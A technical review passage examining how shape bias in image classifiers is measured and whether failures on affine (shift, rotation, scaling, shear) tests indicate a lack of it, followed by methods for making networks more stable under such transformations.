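| Classifier | Shape | Texture | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 | 720 | 240 | 25% |
| B | 60 | 180 | 960 | 25% |
| C | 240 | 240 | 720 | 50% |
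| Random guesser | 75 | 75 | 1,050 | 50% |

A and B get the same score, although B recognises neither shape nor texture in 80% of the images. C recognises as many shapes as A but fewer textures, which is enough to double its shape bias. The random guesser scores 50%, more than any of the four networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested. Reports of shape bias should therefore also include how many answers matched neither cue.

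Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, make the same objection and show that it matters in practice. They tested ImageNet-trained convolutional networks on the original cue-conflict images and allowed any of the networks' labels as an answer. On average, the top answer matched the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%, so three quarters of the answers matched neither. When the researchers allowed only a small set of labels, as most studies do, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. Putting these averages into the formula gives a shape bias of 16% with all the labels and 40% with the small set, for the same networks and images.

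They also reduced the numerical precision of several ResNets in steps, from 32 bits down to 2. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell, but shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose. As a network loses its ability to recognise anything, its answers get closer to random guesses, which could explain the rise.

The images may also exaggerate people's shape bias, because people can't choose a texture they don't recognise. Kim and colleagues asked people to identify one cue at a time and measured agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures.

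### Training on repainted pictures

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks relied on texture because it helps predict ImageNet labels. To test this, they made Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which each picture is redone in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer helps predict the label in these pictures, but the larger shapes mostly survive.

A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on ordinary ImageNet. So convolution doesn't inevitably produce a texture bias.

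The team also used BagNets to check that local patterns were no longer enough to solve the task. These networks combine evidence from small patches without using how distant parts fit together. The table gives the share of pictures for which the correct label was among a network's top five answers, with each network trained and tested on the same collection.

| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
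|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, patches of 33 by 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, patches of 9 by 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Patches of 9 by 9 pixels were enough to reach 70% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, even though they are too small to contain the outline of almost any object. A network can therefore do well on ImageNet without learning much about whole shapes.

The network trained only on repainted pictures labelled 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly with its first answer, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. Training on both collections and then on ImageNet alone raised accuracy to 76.7%. The network with the 81% shape bias was no better overall than the ordinary network on a standard test with 15 kinds of image damage, although the paper's title links higher shape bias to better robustness. Its error score was 77.3, compared with 76.7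 for the ordinary network (lower is better). It coped better with noise and worse with most kinds of blur. The network trained on both collections, without the final training on ImageNet alone, scored 69.3.

### Whole shapes and local contours

A network can respond to shape without using the shape of the whole object. It might recognise the shapes of small parts, such as the curve of an ear or the corner of a table, regardless of how those parts fit together.

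Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested the roles of local features and overall shape separately in *Deep Convolutional Networks Do Not Classify Based on Global Object Shape*. When they scrambled the overall shape of silhouettes but kept the local features, people's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When they changed the fine detail of the contour but kept the overall shape, people had no difficulty, but the networks failed. The researchers concluded that the networks used relations between nearby edges but had no access to the overall shape.

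*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that uses complete pictures. An image generator makes 16 square patches that form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Because both pictures contain the same patches, a model can only tell them apart by the arrangement. A model gets a point if it labels both pictures correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would get both right about 1% of the time.

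The 86 models' scores on the anagrams ranged from almost zero to nearly human level, and ImageNet accuracy predicted them poorly. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels and one trained on captioned images (SigLIP) had similar ImageNet accuracy, 76% and 75%, but scored 24% and 78% on the anagrams.

Training on stylised pictures greatly increased networks' shape bias but hardly changed their anagram scores. These networks had learned to ignore texture, but they probably relied on local contours instead of whole shapes. Across all the models, shape bias and anagram scores had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other.

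Doshi and colleagues restricted self-attention in DINOv2 to find out how the better models combined distant parts. When they let each patch in the middle layers draw only on patches one or two steps away, the anagram score dropped sharply. It barely changed when they blocked those neighbours and left only the distant patches. So the model needed to compare distant parts of the picture to recognise the arrangement.

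### How strong is the bias in newer models?

Shape bias on the cue-conflict images has risen a lot since 2018. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, reported 87% for their largest model. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, used the image generator Imagen as a classifier and measured 99%, slightly above the human figure. They added noise to a picture and had Imagen remove the noise once for each caption, such as "cat" or "dog". The caption that gave the best reconstruction became the label.

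Models that answer questions in words score lower. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, showed the cue-conflict images to a wide range of vision-language models and asked them to choose one of the 16 categories. Shape bias ranged from 53% to 74%. It was about 60% for the version of CLIP that many of these models use to process pictures. The average was 64% when models wrote a short caption and 62% when they chose a category, although individual models could differ a lot between the two tasks. GPT-4V's shape bias excludes the 131 of 1,280 images for which it refused to answer.

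The vision part of these models passes on information about both shape and texture, but the language part then selects one. In the models that Gavrikov and colleagues examined more closely, nearly all of the probability went to a single answer. If that answer is "cat", for example, the output doesn't show that the picture also contains elephant skin. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and the texture were the two most likely answers in only 18% of cases.

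Since these models follow written instructions, a user can ask for the shape or the texture. An automatic search for the best wording moved the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 between 49% and 72%, with little effect on how often it recognised either cue. The search used the same images as the final test, so the range might be narrower on new ones. People are also hard to steer. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore shape and report the texture, the participants' shape bias fell only from 96% to roughly 70%.

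Instructions work much better for some other conflicts. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested recent open models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, on seven kinds of conflict. With two objects side by side, prompts could make four models name either the left or the right one almost every time. It was also easy to steer them towards either an object or a word written across it.

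Prompts had less effect on images that combined the coarse, blurry content of one picture with the fine detail of another. People followed the coarse content in 79.5% of their answers, while no model exceeded 61% without special instructions. Even with the best prompts, the four models reached only 57% to 68%.

A likely reason is that a prompt can only select information that reaches the language part in usable form. Linear classifiers trained on the models' internal values identified the conflicting objects 96% to 99% of the time for position and for objects with text, but at most 72% of the time for coarse and fine content. Adding 32 learned vectors to the vision part of two models raised the share of coarse answers to about 99%. The seven conflicts didn't include shape against texture, so we don't know whether the same method would work there.

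### Are convolutional networks really biased towards texture?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that cue-conflict images can't show how much a network relies on texture in ordinary pictures. The textures in these images also carry colours and bits of contour. They cover the background as well as the object, so they take up more space than the shape. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking on small icons of object outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

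Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, rather than making cues compete, and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 ImageNet pictures from 16 categories. They disrupted the overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the tiles. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shapes. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by turning the pictures grey. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

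| Observer | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The 6-by-6 shuffle hurt performance by far the most, so the researchers concluded that these networks rely mainly on local shape. By contrast, networks for medical images depended more on colour, and those for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

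Part of this disagreement is about definitions. The tiles in the 6-by-6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so the shuffle breaks up anything larger. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a pattern whose statistics stay the same across a region, and explicitly allow it to contain small shapes, like the individual bottles in a crowd of bottles. Some of what Burgert and colleagues call local shape would therefore count as texture in the earlier study. The two studies' findings on overall shape are closer than their titles suggest. The basic ResNet-50 lost slightly less performance from the 3-by-3 shuffle than from smoothing, so it doesn't seem to depend on the outline of the whole object.

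The alterations may also differ in strength. By the team's own measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Even a network that relied equally on shape and texture would probably lose more accuracy under the shuffle.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, point out that such percentages aren't comparable in the first place. Shifting a picture by five pixels sharply lowers its score on the shape measures, although the object is unchanged. They propose a common scale for the damage. First they describe every picture by a fixed set of hand-designed features. Then they compute J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage is

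SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(original)

where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. If J is 4 for the original pictures and 3 after blurring, the index is 0.25. The researchers varied the strength of blurring, which weakens texture, and of a wavy distortion, which disrupts shape, and compared accuracy at equal values of the index. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blur, which points back to texture.

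This reply also has weaknesses. Blur softens contours as well as surfaces. In a preliminary test, it reduced one of the two shape measures to 57% of its original value, so some of the lost accuracy may be due to lost shape. The index may also be unreliable, because Jiang and colleagues fitted up to 512 components to only 800 pictures and then used the same pictures as the baseline. Such a fit can partly memorise individual pictures, which makes any alteration look like a loss of category information.

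Kim and colleagues test shape and texture separately, which avoids both conflicting cues and damaged images. Their collection has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise by texture, such as strawberries. They score a model by the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the correct label in the model's list of answers. For example, if the correct labels for three images rank first, second and fourth, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 = 0.58. They then divide the texture score by the sum of the texture and shape scores to get the texture share. ResNet-50's texture share is 49%, almost even, compared with 77% on the older cue-conflict images. OpenCLIP and DINOv2 lean towards shape.

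This measures how well a model can use each cue, not which cue wins when they disagree. The balance also depends on the choice of categories, since easier shapes would raise every model's shape score. For ResNet-50, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (Girija, 2026) reports a texture bias of 55%, which a change to the network lowers to 30%. Published values for this one design include 49%, 55%, 77% and 78%, so a shape-bias figure means little without the test pictures, the allowed labels and the share of answers that matched neither cue.

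## Does failing an affine test reveal a lack of shape bias?

Failing an affine test does not by itself reveal a lack of shape bias. A model that relies only on shape can fail when an object moves or turns, and one that relies only on texture can pass. Few studies have tested the same models for both shape bias and robustness to affine transformations, but in those that have, some models with a strong shape bias did badly on rotated images.

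### One remark in a table

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* pairs affine tests with shape bias in a table that lists the fuzzer's mutations with a short remark beside each group.

| Mutations | Remark |
|---|---|
| Contrast, brightness | Robustness |
| Translation, scaling, rotation | Shape bias |
| Blurring, stylising | Texture bias |

The text explains only the last row, citing the research on BagNets and cue-conflict images for the claim that blurring and stylising reveal networks' reliance on texture. It gives no argument or source for the affine row. The experiment can't provide that support, because its fault counts combine all seven mutations.

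The remark "shape bias" could mean two things. It could name a weakness, as "texture bias" does in the paper, where it means the habit of relying on texture. A network that fails after a rotation would then rely too much on shape, perhaps on the upright outline of a bottle. But most researchers use "shape bias" for a human-like preference that they think networks lack, and in that sense the same failure would mean that the network relies on shape too little. The rest of the column doesn't show which meaning is intended, because it includes both a strength (robustness) and a weakness (texture bias).

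In the formulas that Kim and colleagues give in their critique of cue-conflict images, shape bias and texture bias always add up to 100%. A network therefore can't be strongly biased towards both, even if it fails both the affine and the restyling tests.

The paper may use "shape" loosely. It says that image classifiers commonly collect shapes in shallow layers and texture in deeper ones. A filter in a shallow layer covers only a few pixels, so "shape" there can only mean edges and corners. Affine mutations move edges, but shape bias means recognising objects by their form.

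### The best case for a link

There is a reasonable argument that failing an affine test reveals a lack of shape bias. Suppose a recogniser f uses only shape in Kendall's sense, which disregards location, size and orientation. If T is a shift, rotation or uniform scaling, then x and T(x) have the same shape, so f(T(x)) = f(x). A recogniser whose answer changes must therefore have used something besides shape.

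A network that fails an affine test is responding to something besides shape. That could be texture, but it could also be the object's position, orientation or size, the background, or the black corners of the rotated frame, and the test doesn't show which.

Shape bias is also a weaker property than the argument assumes. It is a tendency to classify by shape when shape and texture conflict, but in a rotated photograph of a cat, both still indicate a cat. Even in people, a strong shape bias doesn't guarantee recognition after rotation. People chose the shape in 96% of their shape-or-texture decisions on cue-conflict images, yet Irvin Rock's participants often failed to recognise an unfamiliar figure that he had turned by 90 degrees.

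To test for shape bias, we need to change some other cue and leave the shape alone. Hosseini and Poovendran changed colour, reasoning that people recognise objects by shape rather than colour, so a network should still recognise a picture after its colours change. They described each pixel by its hue, its saturation (how colourful it is) and its value (how bright it is). They then shifted the hue of every pixel by the same amount, did the same with the saturation, and left the value unchanged. The network's low worst-case accuracy came from trying up to 1,000 colour changes per picture, but a single random change of hue fooled it on more than 14% of the CIFAR-10 pictures.

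Since the outlines stayed where they were, these failures show that the network depended on colour. Finding out whether it also depended on texture would take a separate test. Hosseini and Poovendran also considered rotated pictures and pointed out that people may find them unnatural because of the black borders and tilted objects.

### A template matcher and a patch counter

We can check the logic with two classifiers simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose every picture is a 4 by 4 grid of tiles and shows either a bottle or a box. A bottle fills the second column and has horizontal stripes. A box fills the four middle tiles and has vertical stripes.

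The template matcher stores the outlines of a bottle and a box and ignores the stripes. It scores each label by counting the filled tiles that the picture shares with that label's outline. An ordinary bottle shares 4 tiles with the bottle outline and 2 with the box outline, so the matcher outputs "bottle".

The patch counter does not use the positions of the tiles. Its score for "bottle" is the number of tiles with horizontal stripes, and its score for "box" is the number with vertical stripes. An ordinary bottle scores 4 for "bottle" and 0 for "box".

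The two classifiers disagree on cue-conflict pictures. The template matcher still classifies a bottle with vertical stripes as a bottle, by 4 to 2, while the patch counter classifies it as a box, by 4 to 0. A box with horizontal stripes is classified as a box by the template matcher and as a bottle by the patch counter. Shape bias is therefore 100% for the template matcher and 0% for the patch counter.

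Shifting an ordinary bottle one tile to the right moves it into the third column, where it shares no tiles with the bottle outline but 2 with the box outline. The template matcher's output therefore changes to "box". The patch counter still finds four tiles with horizontal stripes, so its output stays "bottle". A tester who took failure as a sign of low shape bias would conclude that the patch counter relies on shape and the template matcher doesn't, when the reverse is true.

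Both misclassify the bottle after a quarter turn, for unrelated reasons. The bottle now lies along the second row, where it shares one tile with the bottle outline and two with the box outline. Its stripes have also turned, so the patch counter counts four tiles with vertical stripes and outputs "box".

A shape-based classifier that passes is easy to build. If the template matcher tries each outline at every position and in all four orientations, and keeps the best score, it gives "bottle" 4 and "box" 2 after either change. The table shows the three classifiers' scores, with "bottle" first.

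| | Still answers "bottle" | Changes to "box" |
|---|---|---|
| Shape bias 100% | Searching template matcher: shift 4–2, turn 4–2 | Fixed template matcher: shift 0–2, turn 1–2 |
| Shape bias 0% | Patch counter: shift 4–0 | Patch counter: turn 0–4 |

A network can pass or fail an affine test whether or not it has a shape bias, so neither property implies the other. The two might still be correlated in real networks if training tended to produce them together.

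Some real networks behave rather like the patch counter. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, divided each picture into 32 irregular cells and filled every cell with a random piece of the same photograph. This destroys the object's overall shape but keeps much of its surface. They also made a version of each picture that smoothed away the texture but kept the main edges. With 16 categories to choose from, ResNet101 labelled 98.9% of the original pictures correctly, 84.8% of the shuffled ones and 32.6% of the smoothed ones. We can't predict from these figures how the network would respond to a shift or a rotation.

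### What happens to the texture

An affine transformation acts on every pixel, so it changes an object's surface as well as its outline. For example, if an object has vertical stripes 8 pixels apart, rotating the image by 10 degrees tilts them by 10 degrees, and enlarging it by half spreads them to 12 pixels apart. A horizontal shear with k = 0.5 slants them by 26.6 degrees and reduces their spacing to 7.2 pixels, but it leaves horizontal stripes unchanged.

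| Transformation | Shape of the outline | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | same | same |
| Rotation | same | turned |
| Uniform scaling | same | coarser or finer |
| Unequal scaling | changed | stretched |
| Shear | changed | slanted |

Translation is the worst affine test for detecting reliance on texture. The Gram matrix describes texture without regard to position, so moving an object across a plain background hardly changes it. A recogniser that relied only on this description would therefore be stable under such shifts. When a real network fails after a one-pixel shift, subsampling is a much better explanation than a preference for texture.

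Rotation keeps the strict shape but changes both the texture and the direction of every part of the outline. A network may depend on either, and which one probably varies with the object. Fur and gravel look similar at most angles, but a brick wall has level rows and a standing zebra has mostly upright stripes on its flank. A network that recognised zebras only by upright stripes would fail a rotation test because of texture, while one that recognised bottles only by an upright outline would fail because of shape.

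Scaling can make a texture recogniser fail too. Suppose a network processes patches of 33 by 33 pixels and recognises strawberries by seeds 20 pixels apart. If we enlarge the picture threefold, the seeds are 60 pixels apart, so most patches contain no seed and none contains two in the same row.

A changed answer after shear can be a sign of careful attention to shape. For example, a program that checks whether floor tiles are square should change its answer when the image of a square tile is sheared, because the tile in the image is no longer square.

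### Which part of the picture did the network use?

So far, a test has meant comparing labels. The decision-based metamorphic testing that Yuan and colleagues introduced also compares the regions of the picture that supported each label:

1. DeepLIFT, a tool for explaining networks' outputs, gives every pixel a contribution to the score of the chosen label. The contributions add up to the difference between this picture's score and that of an empty picture.
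2. A threshold, set separately for each picture, separates pixels with clearly positive contributions from the rest.
3. Two standard image operations join neighbouring pixels and remove isolated specks. Yuan and colleagues call the remaining regions visual concepts. A region might be a wheel, an ear or the cross on an ambulance.
4. For an affine mutation, the program undoes the transformation on the regions from the altered picture, so that they line up with those from the original.
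5. The program divides the area that the two sets of regions share by the total area they cover. If they cover 300 and 200 pixels and share 100, the overlap is 100/(300 + 200 − 100) = 0.25.

The researchers checked that the regions matter to the network by erasing everything else from the pictures. On ImageNet, five networks kept their answers for about 96% of the pictures. When the researchers erased the regions instead, every answer changed. The raw DeepLIFT pixels scored only around 50% on both checks.

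They then asked people how little two decisions should overlap to count as different. Fifteen doctoral students with experience in computer vision judged 2,500 pairs of decisions, with three students for each pair. An answer of "same" scored 1, "different" scored −1 and "not sure" scored 0. For pairs with an overlap below 0.2, the average score was around −0.75. Ten other students saw pairs for only two seconds each and gave similar answers.

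Yuan and colleagues therefore count a hidden defect when the label stays the same but the overlap is below 0.2. About 1.5% of the altered pictures changed the network's label, and 20% to 30% of the others had hidden defects. These figures cover all kinds of mutation. Affine mutations had the largest share of overlaps below 0.2, ahead of adversarial noise, style transfer, weather and pixel-level changes.

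An overlap of 0.2 is low. Two unrelated regions that each cover 30% of a picture would share 9% of it on average and together cover 51%, an overlap of about 0.18. But a low overlap isn't always a fault, because a network that can recognise a dog equally well by its ears or its tail may switch between them without harm. The method may also overcount defects when a picture shrinks. The step that removes specks deletes any region less than 3 pixels wide, so at half size it would delete an eye that was 4 pixels wide in the original, even if the network still used it.

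The rotated hummingbird, which the network recognised only by a flower with a similar outline, is the most useful case for the question of shape bias. When the researchers erased everything except the flower, the network still classified the picture as a hummingbird. They suggest that if all the hummingbirds in the training pictures hovered upright, a network could learn to respond to upright objects of that form.

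If this explanation is right, the network behaved like the fixed template matcher. It relied on shape, but only in one orientation, so the rotation showed that it used shape too rigidly rather than too little. A test that compared only the labels would have recorded a pass. This is a single picture, though, and the flower may also have resembled the bird in colour or surface. Running the network again with the flower's outline filled in plain grey would show how much the outline mattered.

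The same gap affects all of the hidden defects, because the regions show where the network found its evidence but not whether it used the outline or the texture there. A region on a bird's wing could matter to the network because of the wing's edge or the texture of its feathers. The students also had different habits. One with a background in computer vision paid particular attention to textures, such as the markings on a bird's plumage.

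The same three researchers wrote this paper and the one with the "shape bias" table. They conclude from the hidden defects that networks are highly sensitive to affine transformations, which change an object's position, viewing angle, size and orientation. They mention texture bias only in connection with style transfer, where the two sets of regions never overlapped by much more than 0.8.

### Models tested for both properties

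In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 collections of unusual pictures, including one of cue-conflict images and one of rotated photographs. Five of the models were ResNet-50 networks with different amounts of adversarial training, in which the network learns from pictures with adversarial noise added.

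Among these five networks, every increase in adversarial training came with a higher shape bias. Networks with more of this training were also more easily disturbed by altered pictures, and a 90-degree rotation caused a 50% drop in accuracy. If shape bias protected networks against affine changes, those with the most adversarial training should have coped best with rotation. Shape bias can therefore rise while robustness to affine changes falls, even when the network's design stays the same. This doesn't show that shape bias causes the weakness, since adversarial training may produce both.

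The three image generators that Jaini and colleagues used as classifiers also had trouble with rotation despite a high shape bias. Besides Imagen, they included Stable Diffusion, with a shape bias of 93%, and Parti, with 92%. All three did about as well as people on most of the 17 collections, but they were considerably worse at recognising rotated pictures. They also struggled to draw a rotated dog when asked for one. They may have seen few rotated objects in training, which would explain both problems without reference to texture.

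The table gives some of the models' shape bias and their average accuracy over all 17 collections, of which rotation is only one.

| Classifier | Shape bias | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% |
| Vision transformer with 22 billion parameters | 87% | 80% |
| CLIP, one wording for each label | 80% | 55% |
| CLIP, 80 wordings for each label | 57% | 71% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L) | 42% | 73% |
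| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% |

Across the ten classifiers that Jaini and colleagues list, the correlation between shape bias and accuracy works out to only 0.13. For CLIP, using more wordings for the labels lowered shape bias by 23 points and raised accuracy by 16 on the same pictures.

Comparing separate studies also gives no sign that a higher shape bias goes with greater stability under small shifts. ConvNeXt-L had a shape bias of 35% in tests by Heinert and colleagues, and a network of that design was the most stable of the four models that Shifman and Weiss tested under random one-pixel shifts. OpenCLIP was the least stable, although models of the CLIP family usually have a higher shape bias than ConvNeXt-L. This evidence is weak because the studies may have used different versions of the models.

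None of these studies reports a correlation between shape bias and accuracy on rotated, scaled or sheared pictures. The test sets from the 2021 study are public and include both cue-conflict images and rotated photographs, so anyone could calculate the correlation for rotation.

Larger studies have compared shape bias with other kinds of robustness. Heinert and colleagues tested 43 classifiers on changes of contrast, filtering and noise, and found that a higher shape bias doesn't necessarily mean higher robustness. RegNetY had a higher shape bias than ConvNeXt-L (46% against 35%) but kept less of its accuracy on the altered pictures (71% against 78%). *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) found that as shape bias rose, models usually did better on pictures in unusual styles and worse on noisy ones. Accuracy on rotated pictures could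 improve, worsen or do neither as shape bias rises.

### Why a correlation could mislead

A correlation between shape bias and stability under rotation across many models would be hard to interpret, because better models tend to be better at several things at once. *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023) found a correlation of 0.45 between shape bias and ordinary accuracy in 624 ImageNet models. If stability under rotation had a correlation of 0.6 with accuracy and no direct connection with shape bias, we would still expect a correlation of 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 between shape bias and stability. With 624 models, a correlation of that size would easily be statistically significant.

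One remedy is to compare models of a single design. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compares 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in their training. In this group, shape bias had a strong negative correlation with ordinary accuracy, the opposite of the result for the 624 mixed models. Many other correlations from earlier research disappeared. Gavrikov and Keuper tested the models on damaged images, sketches, paintings and adversarial noise, but did not test rotation, scaling or shear separately.

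Even so, these 48 networks would be a good starting point for an affine study. A researcher could measure each network's shape bias on upright cue-conflict images and its stability under affine transformations of ordinary photographs, then compare the two, controlling for accuracy. With 48 networks, a simple correlation must exceed about 0.28 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

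### An experiment that could separate the causes

Correlations can't show why a particular network fails. For that, we need to move the shape and the texture separately.

In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) used the same kind of three-picture test as Ritter and colleagues, but with texture in place of colour. With the original cue-conflict images, where the texture also covers the background, ResNet-50 chose the shape 2% of the time. When they made the background white, it chose the shape slightly more often than the texture.

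The researchers then varied the size and position of the objects. With the objects in the centre, every model had a shape bias of at least 90% at the smallest size, but at full size the range was 60% to 100%. They suggest that a larger object shows more of its texture. Scaling an object can therefore change the measured shape bias, even though the shape is the same.

The position of the objects also mattered. With the familiar objects in the centre, even ResNet-50 networks with random, untrained weights had a strong shape bias, probably because objects with the same outline covered the same pixels. In a further test with 16 new shapes and 16 new textures, the untrained networks fell to about 50%, or chance, when the objects were in random places. A high score on centred objects may therefore reflect only template matching.

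Tartaglini and colleagues did not try rotation or shear. An experiment that did could start with a white background and fill each outline with a patch from a large sheet of texture. For every angle, it would need three versions of each picture:

- The outline turns and the texture inside it stays upright.
- The texture turns and the outline stays upright.
- Both turn together, as in an ordinary affine test.

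A white background also prevents rotation from leaving black corners. The sheets should contain only surface patterns. Kim and colleagues show cue-conflict images in which style transfer carried over recognisable contours from the texture picture, so an answer scored as texture may be a response to shape. People should first view the sheets alone to confirm that they can name each texture.

The counts below are invented, for a network that sees 1,200 cue-conflict images upright and then with both cues turned by 45 degrees.

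| Situation | Shape | Texture | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 600 | 400 | 200 | 60% |
| Turned, if the network needs upright outlines | 300 | 400 | 500 | 43% |
| Turned, if it needs upright textures | 600 | 200 | 400 | 75% |
| Turned, if both cues suffer equally | 450 | 300 | 450 | 60% |

The network becomes less reliable in all three cases, but its shape bias can fall, rise or stay the same. Some lost shape answers might also become texture answers, which would lower the shape bias further. Turning the outline and the texture separately helps check which one the network depends on being upright, since turning that one alone should do nearly as much damage as turning both.

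An affine failure would reveal a lack of shape bias only if networks with a low shape bias on upright images failed more often on rotated photographs than networks with a higher one, and if most of their failures came from rotating the texture. If most of the failures came from rotating the outline, the networks would have a problem with how they use shape, and a higher shape bias might make it worse.

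Scaling needs only a small change to the design. The researcher can enlarge the outline while keeping the stripes or seeds inside the same size, or enlarge the pattern inside a fixed outline. Shear is harder to test because it changes the shape itself, so a network that stops giving the shape answer may be right. People would first have to name the same sheared outlines, and the test should stop at the slant where they begin to disagree.

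## What makes models more stable, and does it change their shape bias?

The most effective general way to make a network more stable is to train it on transformed pictures, especially the ones it gets most wrong. Changes to a network's design can guarantee a stable answer, but mainly for whole-pixel shifts and quarter turns. There is little evidence that either approach increases shape bias. In a direct test, training on rotated pictures left shape bias unchanged, and the random cropping used to train most networks lowered it.

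### Training on the hardest copy

Random affine augmentation trains the network on randomly shifted, rotated or rescaled copies of the pictures, with their original labels and a new copy of each picture on every pass. Many of these copies are easy for the network, so it learns little from them. Engstrom and colleagues' worst-of-ten training uses only the hardest of ten copies.

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, added a consistency penalty:

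total error = classification error + λ × disagreement

The disagreement compares the network's probabilities for the original and the altered copy, and λ sets its weight in the sum. Suppose the network gives a photograph a 90% probability of "ship" and 10% of "aeroplane", but 60% and 40% after a rotation. The answer is "ship" both times, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence, one of the measures they used, is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.31. It would be zero if the probabilities matched. Training on the disagreement alone could produce a network that gives every picture the same probabilities, so the classification error has to stay in the sum.

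The table shows accuracy for a 32-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and on photographed house numbers. The worst case is the worst of the 775 combinations of rotation and shift in Engstrom and colleagues' grid.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, worst case | House numbers, unaltered | House numbers, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with small shifts | 92.1% | 9.5% | 95.5% | 18.9% |
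| Random rotations and shifts | 89.9% | 58.3% | 94.0% | 82.6% |
| Random, with penalty | 89.5% | 73.2% | 96.2% | 90.9% |
| Worst of ten | 91.8% | 71.2% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| Worst of ten, with penalty | 90.4% | 77.5% | 96.1% | 92.7% |

Training with the penalty and a single random copy gave slightly higher worst-case accuracy than worst-of-ten training without the penalty. Using the worst of 20 copies instead of ten added little but took about three times as long. Yang and colleagues chose λ by its worst-case accuracy on the test pictures, which makes the penalty look slightly too good. But the penalty helped over a wide range of λ, so this choice probably explains only a small part of the gain.

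Ten random copies can easily miss the worst combination, and the next pass starts with ten new ones. *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Saha and colleagues, 2020) presents Sensei, a tool that carries its search over from one pass to the next. For each picture, Sensei keeps a small set of transformation lists, such as "rotate by 1 degree, shift by 2 pixels, shear by −0.05". Before each pass, it makes new lists by changing one number or by joining parts of two lists. For example, joining the first number of that list to the last two of "−1, −3, 0.1" gives "1, −3, 0.1". Sensei trains on the copy with the largest error and keeps the most harmful lists for the next pass. It always transforms the original picture, so changes don't accumulate as they do in DeepTest.

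Gao and colleagues trained 15 networks on five collections of pictures. They counted a picture as correct only if the network labelled it correctly under every combination of rotation, shift and shear they tried. The average share of correct pictures was 4.8% after ordinary training, 65.8% with random copies, 75.3% with the worst of ten and 79.9% with Sensei. A faster version of Sensei skips pictures the network already handles well, which cut training time by 25% on average.

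Sensei also did much better than retraining a finished network on its failures (70.7% against 43.7% on CIFAR-10), but the retraining lasted only five passes, so the comparison favours Sensei.

### Blurring before subsampling

Training on shifted pictures leaves in place the subsampling that makes networks sensitive to small shifts. For example, max pooling with blocks of two keeps the larger value in each block, so it turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row moves by one position and wraps around at the end, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) changes the layers themselves to reduce this sensitivity.

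Zhang's version takes the largest value in each overlapping pair, blurs the result with the weights 1, 2, 1 (divided by 4), and only then keeps every second value. The two results become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. Each now adds up to 3, while the totals without the blur were 2 and 4.

Zhang measured how often a network gave the same label to two randomly shifted copies of a CIFAR-10 picture. The blur in this test used the wider weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1.

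| | No blur | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without shifts | 88.1% | 96.3% |
| Trained with shifts | 96.6% | 98.4% |

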